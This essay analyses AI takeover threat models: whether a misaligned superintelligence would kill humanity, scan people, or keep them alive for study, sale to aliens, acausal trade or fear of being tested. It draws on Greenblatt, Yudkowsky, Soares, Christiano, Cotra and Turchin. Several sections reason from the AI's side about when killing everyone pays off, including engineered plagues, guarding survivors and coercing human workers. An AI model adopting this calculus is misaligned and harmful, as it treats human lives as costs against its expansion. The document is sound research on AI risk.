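Once an AI had built machines around the Sun, using a few gigawatts of power or gigatonnes of material to keep people alive would make little difference to it. In the most careful estimate of what keeping people alive would take, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the main drawback for the AI would be a delay to its industrial expansion. Industry growing at full speed would make the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To keep people alive, the AI would have to slow down while it built shelters and moved everyone into them, or do more of its building in space.

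Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping the Earth intact would require the most resources, keeping people in shelters fewer, and keeping them only as emulations the fewest. Preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and emulations alone perhaps a trillionth.

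Why would a delay cost anything, if the stars will still be there next year? The universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass out of reach for good, even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light. The furthest galaxies that light leaving today could ever get to are now about 16 billion light years away. Measured against the galaxies themselves, that boundary closes in by about one light year per year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of its radius *r*, so a short delay *t* loses a share of roughly

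3*t*/*r*

with *t* in years and *r* in light years. A month's delay costs 1.6 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of everything within reach, and a year's delay costs 1.9 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Greenblatt's billionth therefore looks safe, since it would allow a delay of more than five years.

His figure of a trillionth for emulations is harder to accept, because by the same formula it corresponds to a delay of only two days, which is very little time to collect and scan eight billion people. The AI might keep the delay close to that by preserving everyone's brain chemically and scanning the brains later, while its factories kept growing. It could also scan only the people it was interested in.

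In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt suggested that once an AI had secured its power, keeping people in their bodies would take between one and a thousand times the resources of running them as emulations. Another participant found this implausible, because keeping people alive for generations should take vastly more resources than storing their scans and never running them. Greenblatt answered that the long-run difference hardly matters to a patient AI, which could give people an entire star and lose less than 10<sup>−20</sup> of its eventual resources. Almost all of the AI's losses would come at the start, when it has to stop people from dying before it has sheltered or scanned them, and he thought the two options would cause comparable delays.

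The doubter then asked whether the AI wouldn't lose much more time if it had to begin with the Moon and Mercury instead of taking the Earth apart at once. Greenblatt replied that it could use the Earth at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, and pause only then. Sparing the planet altogether would cause a longer delay, which he estimated at under three years and probably under one. The doubter came to agree that the initial delay was the main question, but still thought the AI would be giving up a lot of galaxies.

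This supports the hope that an AI would keep people for study, because what matters is how much time and resources keeping them alive would add to scanning them. If the AI has to collect everyone for scanning anyway, both options involve that delay, so it mostly cancels out. Letting the originals die would then save even less than Greenblatt's figures for shelters suggest. But if the AI wants scans of just a few thousand people, the delay doesn't cancel out, and sheltering everyone else would take extra time and resources while providing almost no extra information.

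A month might also be expensive for reasons that have nothing to do with distant galaxies. Greenblatt gives two:

- The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it nearly a thousandth of the total, about 50 million times as much as the galaxies it would lose.
- Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a truce. An AI that stopped to build shelters could then lose a large part of its share to a rival that didn't, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing.

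### Is a billionth a little or a lot?

In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky answers the common argument that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault had when Yudkowsky wrote the essay. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich, though Yudkowsky doesn't deny that he might spend it on something he wanted. Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep us alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, but the size of the solar system won't help us if the AI doesn't want to.

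The argument assumes that the AI has a use for the last half-billionth of the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects that it would, because AI companies train their systems to keep working at hard problems and will keep replacing less persistent systems with more effective ones. He also suggests that a superintelligence might have a hundred different goals, and only one of them would need to be a goal that a little more energy always helps. An AI that settled for modest results might still build a successor that didn't, as a lazy person might hire energetic servants.

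Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive at all to keep people alive would end up killing them. But he thinks many misaligned AIs would have a slight motive, which could be enough when keeping people alive takes only a billionth of an AI's resources.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares a little about something will devote a small share of its resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy peaches every time, rather than apples 1% of the time. If preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI still loses perhaps a hundred billion stars.

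Greenblatt, replying to the commenter rather than to Yudkowsky's essay, distinguished two ways of caring about something. An agent may give it a fixed value, and so lose interest in it as the alternatives get bigger. Or the agent may be willing to devote a certain share of its resources to it, however much it has. Greenblatt meant the second kind, which he thinks people often have, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

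The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let *R* be everything the AI could have and *c* the share that keeping humans would cost. An AI that values humans at a fixed amount *v* keeps them if

*v* > *cR*

while an AI that will spend up to a share *a* of its resources on them keeps them if

*a* > *c*

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have estimated that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, *R* is about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. A billionth of this is 400 billion stars, or four galaxies. An AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand stars would refuse to give up that many. If the same AI could never leave the solar system, it would have only one star, and it would give up half a billionth of the sunlight. The AI that values humanity as a fixed share of its resources would make the same choice in both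 cases.

The commenter thought that caring by shares describes some human behaviour but is a poor model of an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Another participant argued that an AI so insensitive to scale would be bad at many other things. Evidence from people can't remove these reasonable doubts, because human preferences evolved when nobody controlled a galaxy's resources. Greenblatt replied only that it isn't obvious that every advanced mind must value resources in simple proportion to their amount. He didn't claim that superintelligences will care by shares.

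If the AI wants information from humans, the answer depends on why it wants it. Curiosity could have a fixed value, in which case it would be less likely to justify keeping humans alive in a larger universe. But information that protects everything the AI owns becomes more valuable as the AI gains resources. If studying living humans lowered the chance of losing a war with aliens by one in a billion, it would be worth a billionth of the AI's resources, however much it had. Only the reduction beyond what scans could provide would count in favor of keeping people alive.

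### The danger from living people

Greenblatt's estimate of a billionth leaves out the harm that living people might do to the AI. He treats this harm as a separate reason for killing them, and he doubts that a very small motive to keep people alive would outweigh it. In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says people are unlikely to let industry kill them as a side effect without fighting back.

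Even a slight danger from the survivors could outweigh all the other resources the AI would use to keep them alive. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that they build a rival AI and it takes half of the first AI's resources. The expected loss is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> of those resources, or 500 times Greenblatt's highest estimate of what the AI would give up by leaving Earth intact. To bring the expected loss down to a billionth, the AI would have to reduce the chance to one in 500 million.

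Guarding people would take little energy. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a guard with the computing power of a human brain would use a hundredth of a watt on a machine near Landauer's limit. A hundred guards per person would use one watt, while the person's own body uses 100. It is much less clear how far guards could reduce the risk, particularly if people still lived freely across a whole planet. Ten thousand people in a closed habitat would be far easier to watch than eight billion at large, which is another reason to keep the population small.

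Turchin also argues that an AI is most dangerous to us when it is young, since humans can still threaten it and their atoms are worth something to it. The Earth would pose little threat to an AI that had already colonised half the galaxy. He adds that an AI could protect itself by building infrastructure that no human weapon could damage, whereas attempting mass killing would increase resistance.

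An emulation can act only through whatever connections the AI gives it. But scanning everyone wouldn't spare a young AI much danger, because it would first need enough control over eight billion people to get them all into the scanners. By then they would pose little danger to it, though letting them die would still remove the risk that they or their descendants would one day escape its control.

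## Would it have reason to wait before giving up the originals?

An AI that can't yet scan eight billion people probably still needs people to run its power stations. How long it would have reason to keep them alive depends on the order in which it becomes able to run industry without human workers, preserve brains, scan them, and build emulations it can trust. If it could do without people before it could record what they know, killing them would destroy that information for good. If it could scan them first, it could record them while they were still working for it, and would lose much less by killing them once it no longer needed them.

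### How long would an AI need human workers?

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself after every human had died. To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. Cotra points out that misaligned AIs would have to reach this stage before they killed everyone, or they would stop running too. She thinks they might reach it within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

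The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI self-sufficiency to take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. His median was 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra says factories now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't yet very useful. She suspects they are limited more by their software than by their bodies. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts.

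Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate if robots did become as capable as people and production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years. Lee answered that a robot is little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. If an AI had to replace such robots instead of repairing them, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million new ones a year. Production growing at the same rate from 10,000 a year would take about 16 years to reach that level.

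Lee is cautious because he has seen robots that worked well spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence about how fast businesses can deploy robots, since they have to make a profit and get permission from regulators. It is weaker evidence about an AI that had taken control, because the AI's motors would still wear out but it could ignore profit and regulators.

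An AI might also manage with fewer people long before it could manage with none. Lee thinks that at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, an AI could run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did as it told them. But he thinks it would need far more than a few thousand people, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile has one such job, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track the number as it falls, since an AI that needed only a few thousand helpers might be able to coerce or recruit them.

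Some of what the workers contribute is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

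In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a summary of another interview, Cotra expects AIs to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and might no longer need that labour one or two years later. She also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence designs tiny self-copying machines.

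A need for workers is different from the need for information in the replacement argument. An AI that needs miners for their labor will stop needing that labor once it has enough good robots, even if it still finds the miners interesting. Tacit knowledge is a partial exception, because the AI needs something that people know. But it would mostly need this knowledge from skilled workers in particular industries, and it could learn much of it by watching them work.

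Turchin argues that this dependence makes killing everyone pointless as a way for the AI to protect itself. While people can still switch the AI off, it relies on the electricity they produce. By the time it can survive without them, he expects it to be something like a cloud of nanobots in the ocean, which no weapon could destroy. This might be right about nanobots, but it is less convincing about an AI that depends on robots, because a chip factory that needs no workers is still easy to bomb. Such an AI could still be in danger from humans for years after it stopped needing them.

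### Preserving brains before scanning them

In an online exchange, Turchin argued that scanning brains would use a lot of a very young AI's resources, so it might have to keep people alive until later. By then, he said, their atoms would be worth much less to it.

Even a young AI wouldn't gain much from the atoms in human bodies, though it might use the carbon for fuel and tiny machines. All living people together contain roughly 70 million tonnes of carbon, less than the world's coal mines dig up in a week. The AI would have a stronger motive to kill people because they might switch it off, a danger Turchin reckons would be a billion times worse for it than going without the atoms.

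Another participant in the exchange replied that the AI wouldn't need to scan anyone early on. It could freeze people's brains, or fix them with chemicals that hold the tissue in place, and scan them centuries later. The participant expected that by the time the AI could do this for everyone, preservation would take far fewer resources than housing people in space.

Storing the brains would certainly take few resources. Eight billion of them have a volume of about 11 million cubic metres, which would fit in a cube about 220 metres on each side. The labour could be a bigger problem. Suppose preserving a brain well takes one pair of skilled hands an hour. With 100,000 pairs of hands, the AI would need about nine years to preserve everyone, but with 10 million it would need only a month. An AI with enough robots to replace human workers would therefore probably have enough to preserve their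 brains too. There may never be a long period in which it could do without people but had no way to keep what they knew.

An engineered plague might be the safest way for the AI to kill people, because they would have little time to fight back. But most of the victims' brains would decay before the AI could reach them. If it wanted the information in them, it would have to capture people alive or collect their bodies soon after death, which would take longer and give people more chance to resist.

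Preserving brains before anyone can read them is also risky. If the chemicals washed out some detail that memory depends on, the AI might not find out until it tried to emulate someone. It could reduce the risk by keeping some people alive until it had successfully emulated others from preserved brains.

Waiting also loses information, because about 60 million people die every year. Turchin counts even one person's death as an irreversible loss and recommends that the AI look for cures. If it couldn't find any, it could preserve the brains of dying people and lose much less while it waited for better scanners.

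### What is waiting worth?

Turchin advises an AI to put off every irreversible act at least until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. Killing people is one such act. An AI that spares them can still kill them later, and it might first discover a use for them that it hadn't thought of.

A two-period example shows when this advice is good. Suppose keeping everyone alive takes 2 units of the AI's resources in the first period and another 10 in the second. At the end of the first period, the AI will learn whether living humans have a further use. There is a 10% chance that they have one, worth 50 units, and a 90% chance that they have none.

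| What the AI does | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps everyone for both periods | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Waits, then keeps people only if they are useful | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If the AI had to make a final decision at the start, it would kill everyone, since keeping them costs 12 units for an expected benefit of 5. But waiting is better than either, because the AI pays the 10 units only in the one case out of ten where they are worth paying. In general, waiting is better than killing people now if

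*p*(*U* − *K*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding a use, *U* is what the use is worth, *K* is the later cost of keeping people, and *c* is the cost of waiting. Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

The AI has reason to wait only if it expects to learn something by waiting, since otherwise it would lose *c* and gain nothing. That reason also weakens over time. Suppose that *c* is 2 units per period and that each period is half as likely as the one before to reveal a use. The left side of the test is then 4 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The AI would gain by waiting for the first period, break even on the second and lose on the third, so it would stop waiting long before it understood the whole universe.

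Turchin also treats killing people as the only irreversible choice. But if a young AI spares them, they might switch it off or build a rival that takes its resources. It couldn't undo either outcome, so sparing people keeps its options open only if it survives.

### How much of that value would a scan keep?

The example assumes that killing people removes every chance of benefiting from them later. With good scans, an AI could kill everyone and still run emulations if it later found a new use for them. If it had also learned to grow bodies, it might bring people back. Waiting would then be valuable only for uses that the scans couldn't serve.

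Let *s* be the chance that a scan would do as well as a living person for whatever use turned up. If the AI has already scanned everyone, waiting is worthwhile only if

(1 − *s*) × *p*(*U* − *K*) > *c*

With *s* at 90%, the left side falls from 4 units to 0.4, while the loss from waiting is still 2, so the AI would let the originals die. In this example, it would wait only if it thought scans had less than a 50% chance of being good enough.

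It could still wait while keeping only a small group of people alive. Suppose the group uses a tenth as much as everyone would, 0.2 units in the first period and 1 in the second, and would serve any new use equally well. Keeping the group through the first period is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 49, or 0.49 units, which is more than the 0.2 it uses. In a 2017 email that Turchin reprints, Vladimir Slepnev made a similar point about an early version of the letter, writing that arguments from humanity's intellectual value supported keeping only "a handful of humans as lab rats".

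An AI would have to estimate *s* in advance. It couldn't have tested its scans on a use it hadn't thought of, so its estimate should be lower than its tests suggest. That probably isn't a reason to keep eight billion people alive.

Turchin's letter also asks that, if the AI has to kill humanity, it do so as late as possible and reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them and keeping the data almost forever. He adds that matter and computing power will probably be easier to obtain when the AI wants to bring people back. This is sensible advice for an AI that wants to keep its options open. But in giving it, Turchin accepts most of the replacement argument, because an AI that followed it would have no living humans left. He doesn't consider that a good outcome, and elsewhere he has denied that an AI that merely froze everyone would count as friendly.

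### Humans as a backup

When Sotala asked in 2012 for reasons why machines might need people, someone who had interviewed Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who helped to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, passed on two. Vinge compared life to a program whose parts constantly call on one another, so that it is very hard to remove every dependence on any one of them. An AI might think that it no longer needed people and then discover that some obscure valve still needed them. It could check for this by having people stop work in one region for a few months, so the problem is more a reason to replace them gradually than to keep them for good.

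Vinge's other reason was that humans are a kind of backup. If every machine disappeared, people would eventually build up to a singularity again, because it is in their nature.

If a disaster destroyed every computer, an archive of eight billion scanned brains would be useless, but the descendants of a few thousand surviving farmers might build new computers. A software fault shared by every copy of the AI might also stop them all at once and leave people unharmed.

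However, the new civilisation would build its own AI, which might have different goals. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing if humans build an AI that makes staples. Let *q* be the chance that all the machines fail while people survive, and *r* the chance that people would then rebuild an AI with the original goals. As a share of everything the AI could achieve, the backup is worth at most *q* × *r*. If *q* is one in a million and *r* is one in a thousand, that limit is one billionth.

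The AI could raise *r* by leaving people its code and instructions for running it, if they were willing to follow the instructions. But a group that could rebuild industry after the machines had gone could also make trouble while the machines were still running. A spare copy of the AI in a sealed, self-starting factory on a distant moon would be a safer backup, and it would share the AI's goals. Living people would be worth keeping for this purpose only if the AI feared a disaster that could reach all such factories and still leave people alive.

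### The smallpox stocks

Governments have had to make a similar choice about whether to keep samples of the smallpox virus. Their decisions help illustrate the reasoning but are no evidence of what an AI would do, because people made them, partly for political reasons. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and the other near Novosibirsk in Russia, hold the last official samples of the virus, called variola. Scientists have sequenced its genome, so they have something like a scan of it, and they can probably also rebuild it. The World Health Organization's report *Smallpox eradication* (2019) notes that researchers had already made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch.

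Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* describes an early case for destroying the samples, made in 1994 by a committee of ten experts. They unanimously agreed that the danger of an accident or a biological attack outweighed the benefits of research, especially since scientists had alternatives to the live virus. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argued in 2011 that researchers had largely finished the work for which WHO had approved using the virus. If the official samples no longer existed, any new case of smallpox would have to be deliberate. *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the campaigning group People's Health Movement, adds that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both laboratories.

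The argument for keeping the smallpox samples is largely that it preserves the option of using them later. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, reasoned that variola alters the human immune response in ways scientists are only beginning to understand, and that further study might require the intact virus. Dawn reported that at a stormy WHO meeting, the United States and Russia, which hold the samples, wanted to keep them, while other countries wanted them destroyed.

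Scientists could probably rebuild the virus, and each side can use this in its argument, because it means that destroying the samples would lose less but also protect people less. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a 2022 review, concludes that destruction would now be pointless. But WHO's rules prohibit anyone from making live variola from DNA, so a scientist who needed the virus after its destruction couldn't legally recreate it.

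In 2018 WHO's advisers considered which research still needed live smallpox virus. Most thought it was needed to develop new antiviral drugs but not new vaccines, beyond the vaccine studies already approved. They were divided over diagnostic tests. The virus's genetic sequence was therefore enough for some purposes but not others. The value of a human scan would likewise depend on the question being studied.

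The sequences weren't complete either. A WHO plan for 2020 to 2023 had the Russian laboratory sequencing 50 of its remaining 88 samples. In 2014 forgotten vials turned up in a refrigerator at the US National Institutes of Health, and six of them contained live variola, including a previously unrecorded strain. Scientists sequenced all six and then destroyed them. According to the replacement argument, an AI would do the same with people, scanning them and then destroying the originals. But governments kept the main variola collections.

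Keeping a virus is much easier than keeping people, because frozen samples need no food and fit in a few freezers. The closest human equivalent would be a store of frozen embryos, which an AI could keep without sparing anyone now alive.

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, has said several times that the smallpox samples should be destroyed, but has repeatedly postponed the date. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the organisation's advisers now agree that the laboratories should keep the virus for research into smallpox and the related disease mpox. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review the question by 2029.

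## Which reasons for keeping people alive would a scan not satisfy?

A misaligned AI that had learned everything it wanted from humans might still have reasons to keep them alive. It might care a little about what they want. It might expect to sell them to aliens, or suspect that it is in a test and will fail if it kills them. None of these reasons is about getting information from humans, so even a perfect scan of everyone might not satisfy them.

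### Slight kindness

Greenblatt thinks slight kindness might lead a misaligned AI to spend the billionth of its resources needed to keep people alive. By kindness he means respect for the wishes of whoever already exists. To show that this motive is natural, he imagines humans in control of the future who meet aliens that want to stay on their planet and not become material for computers. He doesn't expect the humans to do anything to the aliens that they would consider as bad as death.

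The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a longer case for this in an earlier exchange with Soares. He argued that people care, very slightly, about what actual cows want, and don't just like how cows look. Specially designed cow-shaped objects could satisfy a taste for the look better than cows do. People kill cows for a worthwhile gain, but not for an arbitrarily small one. Christiano guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures happen to exist.

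An AI would need much less kindness than that to keep people alive. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano worked out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and they have this slight kindness. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be 90% confident that an AI would have a million times less. AI companies also train their systems on human writing and reward them for being kind to people, or at least for seeming so. He adds that the messier an AI's motives are, the likelier it is that some tiny part of them is kind. If an AI has *k* separate motives and each has a chance *q* of being kind, the chance that at least one of them is kind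 is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 100 motives at 1% each, this comes to 63%. But the formula assumes the motives are independent, and they may not be, because the same training produced them all. If training left one motive unkind, it could easily have left the other 99 unkind too.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness resulted from a long list of accidents that an AI wouldn't share. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano answers that a long list is evidence against kindness being rare. If ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have some things like that in their history too. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly stupid, whereas companies keep training an AI as it gets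 smarter. The continued training might remove the AI's kindness, but only if kindness made it do worse in training.

A single species is weak evidence about minds in general, but I know of no better evidence in the exchange for either side.

### Respecting people or liking them

Soares doubts that slight kindness would do existing people much good. Replying to Greenblatt's post, he wrote that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people now alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy those preferences. If existing people were the best way, he expects the result would be unpleasant.

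Soares's examples from his exchange with Christiano show what he means by distortion. An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in the way Christiano describes. If he could satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, people trying to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that treated humanity this way would end up with an improved imitation of it, which Soares counts as killing us.

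Christiano replied that most people who want to help someone ask what that person wants. If the creatures they are helping hate the plan, they try something else. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human wellbeing to notice that people don't want it to kill them. This partly persuaded Soares, who came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

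The disagreement matters for scans because different kinds of caring call for different things. Someone who likes dogs in general could replace an old, ill dog with a healthy puppy and be happier for it. Someone who cares what the old dog wants couldn't. The same applies to an AI:

| What the AI cares about | Would a scan do as well as a living person? |
|---|---|
| What existing people want | Only for people who would accept being scanned |
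| Leaving alone whoever is already there | No, unless it could scan people without harming them |
| Having humans, or something like them, around | Yes, and it might edit the scans to suit its taste |
| Keeping a record of where it came from | Yes |

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested the motive in the second row: an AI that respected other beings' boundaries wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of humans it found. The motive in the third row is much less reassuring. One reader of Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research expected that an AI with some leftover concern for humans would nearly always satisfy it with crude simulated people who praised its work all day.

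Respect for people's wishes favours keeping their bodies alive, because many people would regard being scanned and killed as death. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for a slightly kind AI not to upload such people against their will, given how few extra resources it would need to keep them alive. However, an AI could also change what people agree to. One participant in the discussion imagined it offering everyone a choice between death, a bare existence in a shelter, and life as an emulation at a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might choose emulation, but it is debatable whether they would have freely consented.

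Humans also respect others' wishes only up to a point. Another participant described a planet of conscious beings whose accepted morality requires them to build a superintelligence that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. Many humans would want to intervene, however strongly the adults objected. An AI might likewise respect most of our wishes but overrule our wish to stay in our bodies.

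Even an AI that hated killing people might not hate it enough to spare them. The reader who expected simulated flatterers imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Such an AI would give up to 8 million stars to spare eight billion people, which the reader thought would be enough to make it slow its industry. But by the earlier estimate of 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars, a month's delay loses about 6 billion of them, so this AI would let everyone die rather than wait a month.

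### What would a buyer pay for?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them to sell to aliens. As its probes spread through space, it might meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own, and some of them might want to buy humans. One point in the idea's favor is that there could be many buyers. A commenter on Soares's post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want us in a zoo, and answered that a few might care about humans even if the average alien doesn't.

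Yudkowsky and Soares call a version of this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence takes over. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, describes an AI that keeps records of the humans who once lived, meets distant aliens, and sells copies of the records to some of them. The aliens then run digital humans in a kind of zoo for their own purposes, and those humans can debate whether everyone technically died.

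In that story the aliens buy a scan, and most buyers probably would. The AI could transmit a scan at the speed of light and sell it to a thousand buyers. Living people would need food, air and shelter for a journey of perhaps millions of years, and the AI could sell each of them only once. Aliens who wanted to study humans, talk to them or display them would have little reason to pay extra for living people.

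A buyer might still pay more for living people if it cared about what those people had wanted, or wanted proof that the AI had treated them well. The extra payment is what matters. If *p* is the chance of meeting such a buyer, *m* is the extra it would pay and *c* is the extra cost of keeping people alive, the AI has reason to keep them if

*p* × *m* > *c*

Suppose sheltering people delays the AI by a month more than scanning them would, and it loses 1.6 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of its resources as a result. If it has a 1% chance of meeting a buyer of this kind, the extra payment must exceed 1.6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> of its resources, or about six galaxies out of four billion. Aliens with billions of galaxies could offer that much, but they would have to care a great deal about how an unknown species had died.

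They would also need a way to check. A population of contented humans would be very weak evidence, because the AI could have killed everyone, grown new people from stored genomes and taught them a false history. Scans might contain people's memories of how the AI had treated them, but the AI could edit those. Perhaps the aliens' superintelligence could inspect the AI's code and records. An AI that expected this would have to treat people well, unless it thought it could fool the buyers, in which case it could scan everyone and still collect the extra payment.

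The reader who doubted that an AI would be kind was a little more hopeful about aliens, giving them a 5 to 10% chance of making the difference in whether people are kept alive. But the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so that a trillion other happy creatures elsewhere wouldn't make up for it.

Soares is more doubtful than Greenblatt. He finds it plausible that an AI would save our brain states and sell them, but he thinks the story is too specific to be more than 50% likely. Most versions of it also involve a step that people would ordinarily call death. He and Yudkowsky say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that such unlikely cases shouldn't distract from the most likely outcome, in which the AI uses up the Earth and everybody dies. They compare their warning to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison.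 The warning is still a good one even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave them paralysed from the neck down.

### Payment from people it will never meet

The AI might also expect a reward from beings it could never contact. In acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. Suppose that in another branch of a quantum multiverse, humans build an AI that shares their values. They could make some paperclips on the condition that paperclip maximisers in other branches spare the humans there. If a paperclip maximiser predicted this, it would gain paperclips by sparing people, though it would never see those paperclips.

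Whether the humans can afford this depends on how often they succeed. Let *h* be the share of branches in which humans keep control, *a* the share of their resources they give away, and *c* the share that an AI gives up by sparing people. The AI gains from the deal if

*h* × *a* > (1 − *h*) × *c*

If *c* is a billionth and humans succeed in one branch in a thousand, they need to give away only about a millionth of what they have. If they succeed in one in a trillion, even giving away everything would not be enough. The same sceptical reader thought successful branches would be too rare to have much to bargain with. Greenblatt adds that the successful humans might have better uses for their resources, but he still thinks trade matters more than kindness. When someone asked how much of his optimism rested on each, he guessed 60% on trade and 40% on kindness.

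Of the possible trading partners, these distant humans are the least likely to be satisfied with a scan. Aliens might be happy with a copy, but humans would presumably trade for what they would have wanted for themselves, and many would have wanted to stay in their bodies. Some might settle for emulations if that gave everyone a better life.

All this requires an AI that accepts the reasoning. Soares has said that one common form of it looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he examined it closely. Another commenter objected that people rely on helpful strangers when they have given up on solving the problem themselves. That is a reasonable complaint about a safety plan, but it doesn't show that an AI would ignore the payment.

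### Could it be in a test?

In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson proposed a way to influence an AI that had no interest in deals with other worlds. He imagined two futures, one in which people build a friendly AI and one in which they build a rogue AI. He promised that in the first, the friendly AI would simulate rogue AIs that believed they were real and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI would then have to consider that it might be a simulation.

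Turchin recounts that Nelson went further and promised to choose the best promise later. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise, if he had made it in 2007, would have been most likely to turn a rogue AI friendly, and then act as though he had made it. Turchin sees weak points in this because the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson would have access to a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could simulate it, or that anyone would ever build a friendly AI.

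Suppose the AI thinks there is a chance *p* that it is in such a test. If it passes, it receives a reward worth a share *g* of what it could gain by conquering the real universe, and if it fails it gets nothing. Sparing people in the real world costs it *c*. It should spare them if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the superintelligence would lose a billionth by sparing people but gain a millionth if doing so passed a test, it should spare them when it thinks the chance of a test is more than about 0.1%.

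In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson noted several ways the plan might fail. An AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a test. Its makers might program it to assume that its world is real. Or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, so it would not care about simulated paperclips. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible, and worth trying for because so much was at stake.

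A later critic added that a rogue AI could protect itself by removing its own ability to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Someone else replied that this works only if the testers then leave such AIs running, and that it would be a mistake if the testers switch them off too.

Bostrom calls this idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi (2024) defended it again in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, partly in response to Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save us.

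### What would the testers want?

Turchin once estimated how much these possibilities should matter to a young AI. He gave it at least a 10% chance of being in a simulation and a 10% chance of meeting aliens, with a one-in-ten chance in each case that preserving humans would make a difference. That gives

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02

or a 2% risk to the AI that it could avoid by preserving humans. Since 2% is 20 million times a billionth, Turchin's figures would justify sparing people even if he were wrong by a factor of a million.

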